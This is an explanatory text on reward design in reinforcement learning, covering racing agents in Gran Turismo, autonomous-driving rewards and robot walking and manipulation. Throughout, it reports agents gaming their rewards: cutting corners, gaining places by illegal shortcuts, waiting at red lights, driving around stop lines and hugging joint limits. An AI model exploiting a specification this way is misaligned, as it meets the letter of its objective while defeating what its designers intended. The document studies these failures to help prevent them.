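A reward term may need to change from track to track, as the off-course penalty did. It multiplied the time off course by the square of the speed, so a tenth of a second gives 4,000 before weighting at 200 km/h and 9,000 at 300 km/h. The Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans race, is so fast that the values became too large. The researchers made the penalty there proportional to speed instead, which gives 30 for a tenth of a second at 300 km/h. They also doubled the penalty in Sarthe's first and last chicanes because its corners are easy to cut.

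Wurman and colleagues tested the off-course penalty by removing it. On the Maggiore track, the share of laps within the course limits fell from 98% to 90%, and the average best lap slowed from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. Removing the penalty could not have slowed optimal agents unless speed had been worth less to them, so the penalty probably helped the agents learn. A fixed penalty per step, which amounts to a reward based on lap time, also led to slower laps than the normal reward.

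Rewarding progress was enough to produce fast laps but not to win races. If the car ahead was fast, the agent learned to follow it and make progress safely. For example, if overtaking would let the car drive 1 metre per second faster for the next 20 seconds, it would gain 20 metres. If a crash would lose it 10 seconds at 70 metres per second, it would fall 700 metres behind. Overtaking would then increase expected progress only if the risk of a crash was below about 3%. The reward did not include a term for finishing ahead, so following was often the right choice.

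The passing bonus fixed this by rewarding the agent for the distance it gained on each nearby car. The agent lost the same amount when a rival gained on it, so it couldn't gain reward overall by letting a car through and overtaking it again. Removing the bonus lowered the agent's team score in test races.

### Fair contact

Racing rules allow some accidental contact but punish drivers who cause serious collisions. Human judges, called stewards, decide who was at fault, partly by looking at what happened to the cars afterwards. The only collision information the agent got from the game was that cars had touched.

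Wurman and colleagues first tried penalties that depended on who was to blame for a collision. As they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the agents more aggressive. The paper doesn't explain this in detail, but one likely reason is that any rule about blame also defines which collisions carry no penalty for the agent. An agent can then drive into situations where contact is likely but the other driver would be at fault under the rule.

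The final races used a simpler and stricter rule, which described fault less accurately but produced better behaviour. The agent lost reward in every collision, whoever caused it, and lost more for contact that stewards would probably find unacceptable. Agents trained later without parts of these penalties were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting.

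The agent's behavior also depended on its training opponents. An agent trained only against the game's slow built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Training an agent against copies of itself was not enough either, because a human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than a copy would. The researchers therefore mixed several kinds of opponents. They also set up important situations, such as following close behind a car on a long straight, because these may come up only a few times in a race.

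### Results against champions

Sophy learned to get round the track within a few hours and was faster than 95% of human players in a reference dataset within a day or two. It then trained for at least another nine days to gain the last tenths of a second. In time trials in July 2021, three top players tried to beat its lap times and failed:

| Track | Best human lap | Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
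| Maggiore | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Sarthe | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

On the same day, four copies of Sophy raced against a team of four of the world's best players and lost by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers had enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards, so the better result can't be attributed to the reward alone. In the October race at Sarthe, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human players received one penalty and two warnings.

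Sophy's main weakness was strategy. It overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, which sometimes left the rival enough room to use Sophy's slipstream and pass again. It also tried to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, instead of waiting. A bonus for every metre gained on a rival may encourage this behaviour, although Wurman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

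### Rewards after Sophy

Later racing agents have kept most of this structure. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) rewarded progress and penalized leaving the course, touching walls and steering inconsistently. According to the paper, the wall penalty is meant to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly, a tactic similar to the guard-rail trick in the rally game. The paper compared its agent with more than 130,000 human players in each time trial.

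For races against other cars, *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) added a reward for overtaking and a collision penalty equal to the square of the difference in speed between the two cars. Before weighting, the penalty is 1 for a difference of 1 metre per second and 100 for a difference of 10. This penalises dangerous contact much more than light contact, without determining fault.

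*Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) used a similar reward to model a skilled test driver. The agent gained reward for each metre of progress on the racing surface and lost reward near and beyond the track edges and for excessive tyre slip. The slip penalty was part of the objective, because a driver whose tyres last longer can keep up a better average lap time. In Sophy's reward, the slip penalty was a shaping term, included to help the agent learn.

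Other researchers have tried to automate reward design. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave the language model gpt-4o a one-sentence description of the task, which was to win races while following the rules and being a good sport. In each round, gpt-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents' driving using videos and data and picked the best agent. A person then commented on that agent, and gpt-4o used the comments to write the next round of reward functions. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for much longer.

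They repeated the whole process ten times and tested the final agents in four-lap races against 19 of the game's own drivers, starting from last place. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off course or in contact with other cars than the worst of five Sophy agents:

| Method | Valid agents | Better average placing than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reward functions per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
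| One reward function per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten reward functions per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The comparison covers one car on one track, and its limits for valid driving favour Sophy because no Sophy agent could exceed them. Even so, a few rounds of comments from one person were sometimes enough to match a reward that experts had refined over a long time. Without those comments, the agents were often fast but exceeded the limits. Ma and colleagues measured time off course partly because they had seen some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts, which Sophy's off-course penalty was meant to prevent.

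How closely an automatically written reward correlated with Sophy's had almost no relationship with how well its agent placed (a correlation of −0.18). The generated rewards did resemble one another. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the rewards' terms to match one of the best generated rewards, the correlation with that reward rose to nearly 1. The language model had mostly chosen the same terms each time, and much of the difference lay in the weights, which it had set without special tuning.

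*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a weighted sum of hand-written reward terms for Gran Turismo 7, with different terms for time trials and for races against other cars, but learns weights for them instead of having an engineer set them all by hand.

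## Rewards for road driving

In a race, lap time or finishing position measures most of what the designers want. A road driver has to reach a destination without hitting anyone, obey the law and keep the passengers comfortable, and these aims often conflict. Braking hard for a pedestrian is uncomfortable, and passing a broken-down lorry may mean crossing a solid line. The agent receives only one number as its reward, and no game score exists to supply it, so the engineer has to decide how much delay or discomfort to accept to avoid a given risk of a crash.

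*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that matter in a drive, including fuel use, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward formula matches their interests.

Even progress is hard to define. If one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, a reward for the share of the route covered gives both 0.5 on average, but most commuters would choose the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. For example, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Knox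 and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving agent this way.

### Distance before the safety driver intervenes

An engineer can avoid some of these choices by letting a person judge the driving. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues did this in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), where they trained DDPG on a real car. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Ignoring discounting, the return was therefore the distance the car travelled before the driver intervened.

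The car, a small electric Renault Twizy with one camera on its roof, had to follow a 250-metre private road. The network chose the steering angle and target speed. An episode also ended if the speed exceeded 10 km/h. One version of the agent learned directly from the camera's pixels, and another learned from a short numerical summary of each image that a second network (an autoencoder) produced.

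| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| DDPG from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| DDPG from image summaries | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

The best agent drove the whole road without help, although it had covered less than the road's length in training. The reported results are the best for each method, so they don't show how often training would succeed. The 15 minutes of training also don't include the time Kendall and colleagues spent tuning the algorithm's settings in a simulator beforehand.

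The safety driver's interventions became part of the reward. Sometimes the safety driver had to take over because another driver wanted to use the road, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. The researchers therefore added an "undo" command that removed such an episode and restored the networks to their earlier state.

Kendall and colleagues describe the reward as very sparse, because at a constant speed it doesn't change until the driver intervenes. As the agent improves, interventions become rarer and the agent has less to learn from. The reward also doesn't include a destination, so an agent in Britain could get more reward by avoiding difficult right turns across traffic. Their discount factor of 0.9 suited the simple task, but rewards more than 22 decisions ahead counted for less than a tenth of their value.

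### The usual weighted sum

Most driving researchers write a formula with several terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical one:

reward = a × (progress along the lane) + b × (speed / 80 km/h) − c × (distance from the lane's centre / lane width) + final reward

The final reward is positive if the car completes the route and negative if it crashes or leaves the road. The first two terms both reward forward movement, which Knox and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Because they overlap, an engineer can't tell from one weight alone how strongly the formula rewards speed relative to safety.

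The crash penalty is often surprisingly small. Knox and colleagues reproduce a reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 for city driving. Every tenth of a second, a car moving at 5 metres per second earns 5 points for its speed and loses 0.1 as a time penalty. It loses 10 points for a collision, about as much as it earns in two tenths of a second. A collision also ends the episode, and the agent loses much more from the points it can no longer earn. But a parked car doesn't earn those points either, so losing them gives the agent no reason to stay parked when driving is too dangerous.

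### The crash-indifference test

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for rewards like these and applied them to 19 papers on driving, studying ten in detail. One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would presumably prefer the parked car. Nine papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the car that crashed had the higher return. One of the seven was about a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

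A stricter check asks how likely a crash would have to be before the agent did better by staying parked. If p is the probability of completing the trip, the two choices are equally good when

return(parked) = p × return(completed) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Suppose a completed trip earns 1,000 points, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when 1,000p − 100(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/11. Driving therefore has the higher expected return as long as the probability of a crash is below 10/11, or about 91%.

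Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance per crash, counting half a trip for each drive that ends in one. With trips of 10 km, different penalties give these limits:

| Crash penalty | Highest crash probability at which driving pays | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 6 km |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 105 km |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,005 km |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% | about 1 million km |

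A penalty large enough for real roads would be 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip. Rare values of this size can dominate a critic's training, as the uncapped speed penalties did in the pendulum and robot arm experiments.

None of the nine published rewards required the agent to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of their crash rate. Even the strictest reward favoured driving over staying parked at about 2,000 times that crash rate. That reward, from the 2019 paper *LeTS-Drive*, subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v metres per second, or 25,500 at 5 metres per second. But it also subtracts 0.1 per time step, so a parked car loses 120 points by the two-minute limit. If a successful trip takes one minute and loses 60 points, driving scores better than parking unless the car crashes more than about once in every 425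 trips.

Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a large penalty it may correctly learn that it shouldn't drive and then never practise. The DDPG agent in *SECRM-2D* (2024) often stood still early in training but later learned to drive efficiently. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the crash penalty to its proper value.

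The test also leaves out discounting, because Knox and colleagues wanted to judge the task that the designers had specified. A discount can reverse the result. Suppose that in the invented case a trip takes 3,000 steps, a crash happens after 1,500 and γ = 0.99. The reward for completing the trip then shrinks so much more than the crash penalty that driving is worthwhile only if the car crashes less than about once in 350,000 trips. But both discounted values are far below one thousandth of a point, so a critic could hardly distinguish either from zero. A reward that passes the test may therefore produce an agent with a different risk tolerance.

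The remaining checks look for shaping terms, loopholes, missing or overlapping terms, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping terms, for example to keep the car in the centre of its lane or discourage lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a driver who is swerving. Knox and colleagues studied eight shaped rewards closely, and none of the papers that used them separated the shaping from the real objective or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so readers usually could not have run these tests without contacting the researchers.

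### Rewards built from a benchmark's own score

In road driving, the closest equivalent to a game score is the score on a benchmark, a standard set of simulated situations for comparing driving programs. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction. nuPlan, which is built on recordings of real traffic, averages scores for progress, safe distances, speed-limit compliance and comfort, but sets the total to zero for serious failures such as collisions.

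Researchers now use benchmark scores directly as rewards. *FactorDrive* (2026) includes PDMS, a score from the NAVSIM benchmark, as a reward, and *STEER* (2026) uses PDMS as its main measure of a planned path's quality. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that trains a small network to predict a related score and uses the predictions as rewards for PPO.

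When a benchmark's score is used as the reward, training improves the number researchers use to compare their programs, but they can no longer use that number to detect a mismatch between the reward and good driving. Benchmarks also define good driving differently. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan doesn't penalize red-light violations, but it lowers the comfort score for hard braking and heavily rewards progress, so an agent trained on its score could score higher by driving through the light.

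### CaRL and the case for one main reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, designed a reward that closely follows CARLA's score:

reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor p is normally 1 and drops below 1 while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or another serious infraction ends the episode. T is a small final penalty of 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for everything else.

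Suppose a car completes 0.2% of its route in one step and the factor for speeding is 0.5. It earns 0.2 within the speed limit and 0.1 above it. If it stands still, it earns 0 however well it is centred in its lane, whereas with a weighted sum it could still earn points for its position and direction.

Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL's reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent. Roach's reward has separate terms for how closely the car matches the speed, position and direction given by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is 0, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Most of them eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down before green lights. With CaRL's reward, an agent can earn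 at most 100 points on a route, and it earns none of them by waiting.

The two rewards also reacted differently to the size of PPO's mini-batches, the groups of samples from which it calculates each update. The table gives the average CARLA driving score out of 100 and its standard deviation over five training runs:

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
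| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped with small mini-batches, but with larger ones, agents trained on it got stuck standing still on many routes, where standing still earned them good position and direction rewards. Jaeger and colleagues think that larger mini-batches smooth out the random variation between updates that would otherwise help the agent escape. Larger mini-batches also leave fewer updates for the same amount of data, which may be another reason. The stuck agents had begun to accelerate by the end of training, so some might have recovered with more time.

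Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues then trained their agent on 300 million samples in mini-batches of 16,384, and its score rose to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings and about a thirtieth of the data, so the 42-point difference combines the effects of the reward, the settings and the amount of training. A rule-based program that receives advance information about each test situation scored 73.

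On nuPlan, the agent scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, more than any earlier learned planner, but a rule-based planner scored 92.1. Simulations in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early had no further incentive to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a second reward term, a small bonus for every step without a serious infraction.

CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' first crash test because it ranks a car that crashes halfway above one that stays parked. The crashed car earns 50 points and loses 1, while the parked car gets 0. CARLA's own score has the same flaw, giving the parked car 0 and the crashed car more. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty, T, small so that early crashes would not teach the agent to stay parked. CaRL's reward still ranks completing the trip without a crash highest, and an agent that crashes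 forfeits the points for the rest of the route. Without discounting, an agent that can always wait for a safe gap gains nothing by taking a risk. The flaw matters when every way of completing the trip is dangerous, for example on an icy road, where a sensible driver would stay at home.

These results may not carry over to DDPG. Jaeger and colleagues think PPO's sums of actual rewards may make up for the lack of detailed guidance in their reward. They warn that learning from this reward could be harder with SAC, which, like DDPG, relies on the critic's predictions in its targets.

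### Self-play with random weights

A driving agent also needs other road users to practise with. In self-play, it trains against copies of itself, so the traffic improves as the agent does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy this way with PPO in the Gigaflow simulator, where one network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

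"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" describes its reward as minimalistic, but the reward has at least seven terms. Agents gain reward for reaching their goals and for driving centred in and aligned with their lane. They lose reward for collisions, red lights, stop signs, and strong or jerky acceleration. Unusually, each agent receives its own random weights for these terms, which the network takes as part of its input. The same network therefore learns to drive cautiously with one set of weights and to run red lights with another.

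This lets researchers choose the weights after training, when they can see how the agent drives under each setting. It also provides varied opponents. An agent sees only its own weights, so it has to cope with drivers who may or may not stop at a red light. Sophy's designers had mixed several kinds of opponents for a similar reason.

The policy beat the best specialised programs on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them or using their scores as rewards. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 situations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and attributed all 15 to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In long simulations where it drove among copies of itself, the policy averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents. These figures don't show how it would drive on real roads, and *TerraZero* (2026) notes that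 Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their better agent at completing routes scored 29 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They used a network about a tenth of the size, and this agent trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, so the gap is not necessarily due to the reward. But they traced two common faults to what the reward measured:

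- **Red lights:** The simulator drew the stop line only across the lane entering a junction, and agents lost reward for crossing it on red. Some drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines running a red light more strictly than their simulator did.
- **Stop signs:** The reward had no penalty for ignoring them, because the map did not distinguish them from signs to give way. The agent usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14% of 117 violations, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

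Their formula also shows how little some recent rewards penalise crashes. An agent earns 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints along its route, so a completed trip is worth 2 points. With the largest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points. A car that crashes at this speed after four waypoints ends with −1 point. Without the small rewards for lane position and movement, driving earns more on average than staying parked if the probability of such a crash is below 67%.

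### Tests with unfamiliar traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple rewards and more training are enough. They trained PPO agents in self-play for up to 100 billion steps, using two different rewards. One covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and lane alignment.

Agents trained with the simple reward almost never caused a collision with copies of themselves. In traffic that followed a standard rule-based model, their collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with training. The longer reward had the same problem, with an even larger gap. Neither reward had taught the agents to deal with drivers unlike themselves. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's random weights an effective solution, but note that they require a huge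 amount of training and that someone still has to choose their range.

The simple reward also produced uncomfortable driving. On nuPlan's Val14 test, the agent scored 67.2 overall and 39.2 for comfort, while a rule-based planner scored 92.1 and 94.7. But in 1,000 crowded situations with rule-based traffic, the agent scored 46.7 and the same planner 24.0, because the planner was too cautious to complete many of them. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that Val14 is too easy, since following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a high score. This makes CaRL's good result on the same test weaker evidence for simple rewards.

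CaRL scores 90.6 on Val14, far above the three-term agent's 67.2, although both teams call their rewards simple. CaRL multiplies its reward by factors for speed limits and comfort, which the three-term reward leaves out. The agents also trained in different traffic, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a reward doesn't need to specify how to drive, but does need to include the qualities the designers want in the driving.

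Some of those qualities, such as behaving as other drivers expect, are hard to put into a formula. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play agents can drift away from human habits and become unable to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested a small amount of human driving data as a remedy. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of demonstrations reduced the rate of at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps without any human data reduced it to 5.8%.

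## Hand-designed rewards for walking and manipulation

A two-legged robot has to balance even to stand still, so rewards for walking include terms for staying upright as well as for moving. A robot arm has to reach and grasp an object before it can do anything useful with it, and a reward for the finished task gives no guidance during these early stages.

### The parts of a walking reward

A basic reward for a simulated walking robot is

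reward = forward speed − effort + upright bonus

Effort is usually the sum of the squared torques or actions. The upright bonus is a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. A fall ends the episode, which avoids wasting time simulating a robot that is lying on the ground. The robot also loses all its future rewards, so termination acts as a penalty whose size depends on the other reward terms.

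The speed term defines the task but doesn't specify a gait. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that met a specification in unintended ways, includes a simulated body with muscles that learned to run by hopping, diving and "pigeon jumps". This is a fault if the designers wanted the body to run like a human, but not if they only wanted speed.

### When standing still pays

When a fall ends the episode, an upright bonus favours policies that keep the robot on its feet longest. If episodes never ended, the bonus would add the same amount to every policy's return and leave their ranking unchanged.

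Suppose walking earns 1.5 per step for speed and costs 0.5 for effort, while standing still earns and costs nothing. A robot that is still learning to walk has a 2% chance of falling at each step, and one that stands still never falls. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are:

| Upright bonus per step | Standing still | Clumsy walking | Walking pays if falls are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | any rate |
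| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 1 in 20 steps |
| 1 | 100 | 67 | 1 in 99 steps |
| 5 | 500 | 201 | 1 in 495 steps |

A robot that never falls earns more by walking than by standing, whatever the bonus, so walking is still the best policy. But with a bonus of 1 or 5, early attempts at walking lower the agent's return, and it may settle into standing still before it learns to walk well. A smaller bonus helps, as does starting from a policy that can already take a few steps.

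Rewards for keeping an episode going cause similar problems in other tasks. *Specification Gaming Examples* also lists a simulated pancake-making robot that threw the pancake as high as it could, because this kept the pancake off the ground longer.

### When an early fall pays

Leaving out the bonus causes the opposite problem if the remaining terms are all penalties. For example, a reward might subtract both effort and the gap between the robot's speed and a commanded speed. This reward is never above zero, and a fall ends the penalties.

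Suppose a robot that walks well gets a reward of −0.3 per step, and one that topples over immediately gets −1 per step for 10 steps before the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is −30 for walking forever and about −9.6 for falling. Falling is therefore the better policy even for a robot that can walk perfectly, just as crashing early was better for the racing car that lost a point at every step.

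The engineer can make walking the better policy in this example in at least three ways: add an upright bonus of more than about 0.23 per step, penalize the fall by more than about 22, or let the episode continue after a fall, so that a robot on the ground keeps losing 1 per step and ends up with −100. However, the bonus can make standing still attractive, a large penalty is a rare extreme value for the critic to learn, and longer episodes fill the training data with robots lying down.

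### A humanoid's reward in 2026

Current walking robots usually have to follow a commanded speed instead of running as fast as they can. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) describes a simulated humanoid trained with PPO that is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy controls 11 leg and waist joints 50 times per second.

The first three terms below come from this robot's reward. Bora recommends the fourth for every joint the policy controls, and Zhang and colleagues list the last two among the usual terms in locomotion rewards.

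| Term | Form | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the commanded speed c | exp(−(c − v)² / σ²) | Task |
| Stand still when the command is zero | −1.5 × speed | Task |
| Turn the waist to a commanded angle | exp(−(angle error)² / 0.2²) | Task |
| Keep joints away from their limits | Penalty near the limit | Hardware |
| Limit torque | Penalty on torque | Hardware |
| Avoid sudden changes | Penalty on the change in action | Hardware |

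High torques overheat motors, and abrupt changes in the action shake the joints and wear out the gears. Neither damages a simulated robot, so the agent has no incentive to avoid them unless the reward penalizes them. A physical robot can't keep walking with broken gears, so for it these penalties are part of the task objective.

Bora removed the penalty on waist movement when training a humanoid on rough terrain, using settings from a robot that turns at the hips instead of the waist. The humanoid's waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step, which would have constantly pressed a physical robot's joint against its stop. Adding a commanded waist angle to the reward fixed the problem. The logged results of the flawed policy had looked better than those of the corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%.

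The extra term for standing still addresses a subtler problem, which is that the first term in the table barely penalises slow drift because its formula is flat at the peak. The first term gives 1 when the robot matches the command exactly, and with σ = 0.5 it still gives 0.85 when a robot that should be standing drifts at 0.2 metres per second. If drifting makes balancing even slightly easier, some drift is optimal.

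Suppose that drifting at speed v brings a benefit of 0.3v through better balance. The first term falls by about 4v², so the best speed under that term alone is about 0.04 metres per second. The additional penalty of 1.5v outweighs the benefit at any speed, so standing still becomes optimal. Bora's robot crept forward every time it was commanded to stand still, and the new term reduced its drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

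### Does a robot need a penalty for speed?

Many robot rewards also subtract the squared speed of the joints to make the robot slow and stop at its target. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the task requires this term or engineers inherited it from older methods.

One such method is trajectory optimisation, in which a program calculates a whole sequence of states and actions from the equations of motion. Its solver uses the curvature of the objective to improve the sequence step by step. If the objective depends only on positions, it can be flat in some directions that the equations of motion also leave free, so the solver has no unique next step. Penalising squared speed adds curvature in those directions.

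Zhang and colleagues tested a speed penalty on the Acrobot and the Pendubot, two-link pendulums with a motor at only one joint. Without the penalty, the solver kept the Acrobot balanced for 1.41 seconds on average, and moderate penalties raised this to between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds. The Pendubot hardly balanced at all without a penalty, but stayed balanced for 3.8 seconds with the best penalty. Very large penalties made performance very poor on both. The paper describes the penalty as required by classical methods, but the Acrobot's result without it suggests that it is sometimes helpful rather than necessary.

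Reinforcement learning can get the same guidance from future rewards. Suppose a pendulum swings up quickly and earns 1 for every step near the top. With γ = 0.99, its return is 100 if it brakes and stays there, but only 4.9 if it passes through in five steps. The reward on the current step is the same either way, so the difference of about 95 comes entirely from later rewards. A critic that receives the speed as input can learn this difference, and PPO then makes braking more likely.

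They tested this argument on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs for each setting. An attempt counted as successful only if the robot was close to the target and moving slowly. The table shows results for six of the tasks, with no speed penalty in the reward. "Hold" is the longest unbroken time in the target state, averaged over attempts.

| Task | Success rate | Hold | Hold if the policy can't observe speeds |
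|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | 97% | 7.00 s | 0.0002 s |
| Pole on a cart | 100% | 7.81 s | 0.63 s |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 100% | 8.88 s | 0.02 s |
| Quadcopter | 89% | 10.09 s | 0 s |
| Seven-joint arm (Franka) | 87% | 14.86 s | 11.54 s |
| Humanoid | 100% | 6.74 s | 5.28 s |

The seventh task, the Acrobot, also had a 100% success rate without the penalty. With the largest penalty tested, the Acrobot and the double pendulum never succeeded. The arm's hold time fell to 1.46 seconds and the humanoid's to 0.09 seconds.

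The last column shows that speed still matters as an observation. Without it, the double pendulum reached the target state in 99.5% of attempts but left almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues proved that this has to happen in systems without friction. A force that depends smoothly on position alone acts like a spring, which returns the energy it absorbs, so the system can't settle. Braking requires a force that depends on speed. Performance fell less for the arm and the humanoid, probably because the arm's built-in joint controller and the humanoid's contact with the ground provide some braking.

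A speed penalty did help when the reward left part of the robot's posture undefined. The Franka arm has seven joints, but a hand's position and orientation take only six numbers, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays still. When the reward covered only the hand's pose, the arm was slow enough to pass the speed test 9% of the time, compared with 76% when the reward specified all the joint angles. Adding a speed penalty with a weight of 0.001 raised the 9% to 78% and gave an average hold of 15.13 seconds.

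A reward that specifies the whole posture therefore doesn't need a speed penalty. But if only the hand's position matters, a tiny speed penalty is easier to write than a full set of target angles. The experiments cover only simulated robots trained with PPO to reach a target and stay there. In walking, speed is part of the task, so a walking reward still needs its speed term.

### Distance terms for robot arms

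Rewards for manipulation usually start with distances. In Pusher, a simulated arm pushes an object to a goal. The default reward, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, subtracts the distance from the object to the goal, 0.5 times the distance from the arm to the object, and 0.1 times the control effort. Moving the arm 10 centimetres closer to the object raises the reward by 0.05 per step, and pushing the object 10 centimetres closer to the goal raises it by 0.1.

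The first distance guides the arm before it touches the object. The dense version of FetchPush, a similar task with a Fetch robot arm, omits this distance. The Farama Foundation describes its reward as minus the distance from the block to the goal. This reward stays the same until the arm moves the block, so an agent that hasn't yet found the block learns as little from it as from a sparse reward.

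Rewards based on distance can also discourage useful movements. If the arm is between the object and the goal, it has to go round to the far side of the object before it can push, and moving away from the object to do so lowers the reward at first. The problem is worse in tasks with several steps, because closing the fingers, lifting and letting go are all necessary but don't reduce the distance from the hand to the object. Engineers therefore often use staged rewards, which increase as the arm completes each part of the task, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing.

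### Learning to stack Lego bricks

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) used staged rewards to teach a simulated Jaco arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The policy set the speeds of six arm joints and three fingers. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and started with the arm in a random position.

They used DDPG but tried up to 40 network updates per time step, instead of the original algorithm's one. They also ran 16 simulated robots in parallel to collect data and train shared networks.

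They first trained the parts of the task separately, with a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After a million steps, ordinary DDPG had made no visible progress at stacking a brick that was already in the gripper, and only a few of its agents had learned to grasp. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 steps for stacking and 300,000 for grasping. Sparse rewards were therefore enough for short tasks, if the algorithm used its data efficiently.

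For the full task, with both bricks on the table, random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack. Popov and colleagues wrote these reward components:

| Component | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Fingertips approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising smoothly |
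| Held brick approaching its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising smoothly |

They compared four combinations, training ten agents for each. They also tested each reward with easier starts, in which some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper:

| Reward | Always starting with both bricks on the table | With some easier starts |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
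| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, slowly | Some agents learned to stack |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Grasped sooner but did not stack | Improved |
| All five components | Learned to stack | Learned faster and more reliably |

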